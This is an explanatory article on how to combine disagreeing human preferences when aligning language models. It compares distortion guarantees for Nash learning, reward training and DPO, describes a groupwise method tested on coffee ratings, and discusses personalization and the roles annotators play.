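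If one response beats every other in direct comparisons and the distance limit allows it, the Nash policy always gives that response. In the earlier three-option table, that response is a. It has the highest expected utility, although the fitted scores rank b first. If the majorities form a cycle, with 60% preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time.

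The proof of the guarantee is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(s × (u − v)) − ½ ≤ s × (u/4 − ℓ × v), where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½) / s

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any allowed policy, including the best policy, meaning the one with the highest average utility. If we take u from the Nash policy and v from the best policy and average over users and responses, the left side is therefore at least zero. The right side must then be at least zero too, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. This factor equals the lower bound given earlier, about s/2 when s is large. The guarantee holds however often each pair appears in the data, and it still holds when developers penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model instead of setting a fixed limit on how far it can move.

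Standard reward training and DPO have the same distortion as each other in this analysis, and their guarantees are worse:

| Conditions | Nash learning | Reward training and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on distance from the reference model, responses drawn independently | About s/2 | At least about s, at most about s²/4 |
| Limited distance, with data very unlike the reference model's output | About s/2 | Can grow exponentially with s |
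| Responses in a pair not drawn independently | About s/2 | Can be unbounded |

The figures are for large s and unlimited data, and the lower bounds for reward training need at least three responses.

An example with s = 10 shows how the exponential case arises. Three users in 10,000 value response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. Everyone else values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. Suppose c appears in almost every comparison. Both a and b nearly always lose to it, but b wins slightly more often because of the few users who value it (about 3.5 times in 10,000, against 2.7 for a). The fitted score for b is therefore higher. If the reference model almost never gives c, the distance limit prevents the policy from switching to c, so it picks b over a, even though b's average utility is more than 300 times lower. Nash learning would use the direct comparison between a and b, in which 73% of users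 choose a.

No developer will meet exactly this case, since measuring win rates of a few in 10,000 takes an enormous dataset. The case also relies on a mismatch between the training comparisons and the reference model's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model itself, where the only known lower bound is about s. Developers commonly collect data this way, so the exponential result may have little relevance to that practice.

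Nash learning doesn't protect minorities either. Dividing the college-admissions utilities by 10 puts them between 0 and 1, with s = 10. The grant information gets 41.5% of the votes, so the Nash policy gives every student essay tips if the distance limit allows it. The grant information has 2.5 times the average utility of the tips, well within the guarantee of 5.

### A guarantee for every group

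An average over the whole population can hide large losses in part of it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash guarantee to every group the developer names in advance, such as people over 60 or people who work from home. The system has to know which groups a user belongs to, for example from account settings, and may respond differently to different users.

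The developer could run Nash learning separately on each group if the groups didn't overlap, but someone can be over 60 and work from home. Treating each combination separately would divide the data too finely, since 20 overlapping groups can produce over a million combinations. The new method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps one policy and one weight for each named group. It serves each user a weighted mixture of their groups' policies, and each comparison updates all of those policies. The final system averages the mixtures from all rounds of training.

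With enough data, the distortion within each group is at most the same factor of about s/2, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If that group makes up 2% of users, the total number of comparisons needed is ten times what it would be at 20%.

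The guarantee improves if the members of a group agree. When they share a favourite response that the system is allowed to give, the distortion approaches 1. This suggests grouping people by what they want, although the guarantee holds for any grouping.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into a single comparison for training, and used other people's ratings to measure the results in six overlapping groups. The table shows the distortion in the worst-served group, with a second test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played different readers and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?":

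| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, random choice left the worst-served group better off than Nash learning did. Learning from the whole population raised average utility but lowered it in several groups. Random choice did badly on the answers partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

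Simulated users in these tests always chose the option they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite s, where the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply. With noisier choices (s = 4), GLHF still did better than Nash learning (1.09 against 1.27 for coffee). The researchers call both studies exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data. Each test also had only one question and a short list of options, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a language model that writes its own answers to many prompts.

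### Personal policies and shared standards

If the cooking assistant could ask its users about their experience, it could give brief recipes to experienced cooks and lessons to beginners. The average utility would be 8.8, the lowest would be 4, and nobody would have any regret. All three rules would favour this arrangement.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that personalization would help people with minority tastes without making things worse for anyone else. A single reward serves an "average user" who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets a system that is wrong for them in all three respects.

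That last claim depends on how well the system knows its users, and the gains described earlier on real choices were modest. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized text tasks, but better results on such tasks don't guarantee that a system can predict which answer someone will prefer.

The case for shared standards is that people should know what to expect from a system, receive fair treatment, and be able to hold its developer accountable. An auditor can test one policy, but if every user has a different one, each may fail differently. Personalization also gives a system the information it would need to manipulate someone, and it may reinforce people's existing opinions.

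Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", which divides behaviour into three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalize freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalize with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

The dividing line is whether the behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects other people. She adds that users should be able to see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.

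This answers much of the accountability objection, because auditors could still test the fixed part. Her reply on manipulation is less convincing. She argues that a system designed for the majority also manipulates people, by making them more alike, and cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That harm is real, but a uniform system can't target one person's weaknesses as a personalized system can.

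The boundaries also have to be the same for everyone. A developer must decide what counts as misinformation, which topics are sensitive, and when a political answer affects other people, and users will disagree about all of these. Gârbacea proposes open deliberation and a right to contest the results. Personalization therefore leaves fewer questions that need a shared answer, but those are often the most divisive.

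### What the labels are for

Whether max-min, expected utility or a majority vote is appropriate depends partly on why the developer asked annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, providing evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of the public.

Suppose 80 annotators say that a joke is acceptable and 20 say it is offensive. If the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgment, the designers can look at the joke and overrule either side. Disagreement is then error, and a majority label is usually good enough. OpenAI's InstructGPT project largely worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators for agreement with the researchers. On this view, max-min across annotators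 would make no sense, because it would protect annotators who had misunderstood the instructions.

If the labels are evidence, how to combine them depends on what they are evidence of. For a factual question, such as whether a medication dose is correct, a majority can be more reliable than any one person. If nine annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time. For these questions, annotators' expertise matters more than how well they represent the population, and a few people who know the subject may deserve more weight than a large majority.

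Labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks. In that case, the 80/20 split is the finding, and Coyne argues that the developer should keep the proportions instead of reducing them to a single verdict. Labels are also evidence when the developer uses expected utility to serve people's interests, because annotators' choices indicate how much users value each response. Distortion measures how misleading those choices can be.

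When annotators have authority, their decision counts even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne compares a group with this authority to a small legislature. He argues that it needs to be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the designers must agree to be bound by its decisions. A single crowdworker doesn't have this authority, and neither does a pool from which the company has removed people who disagreed with it.

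Majority rule is a natural starting point for a group with authority. Nash learning follows a similar principle, choosing a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a majority vote. But a minority that loses every vote has reason to complain, which is an argument for a proportional or max-min rule. Coyne thinks choosing between such rules requires moral argument about fairness. A method related to max-min gives priority to the groups with the highest losses, and he classes it under authority because its designers defend it on egalitarian grounds.

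Many projects mix these roles without saying so. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, their own views or the standards of their community. The dataset may combine all three, and no aggregation rule can separate them afterwards. Coyne also warns that a company could claim to follow the public's judgment while keeping control over the outcome, and so appear less responsible for the harm its system causes.

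Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for different kinds of question. Designers could decide on style, experts could check facts, a representative sample could show what people find offensive, and a panel with real authority could decide how the system handles political controversies. For example, he accepts that there is a correct answer to who won the 2020 US presidential election, but thinks the decision on whether a chatbot should refuse to give it needs democratic input.

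Gârbacea and Coyne disagree about style. Gârbacea considers tone and length the clearest cases for personalization, while Coyne thinks a company may decide them because it owns the product. A company could satisfy both by choosing to let users set the tone, but they would still differ on whether users have a claim to that choice.

The results of separate processes also have to be combined in one system. If the designers' rules on style favour a short answer and the experts want a long warning, someone has to decide how much weight each gets. Coyne leaves this question open but points out that his three models apply here too. The designers could set the weights themselves, look for evidence about which weights work best, or hand the decision to a representative group.
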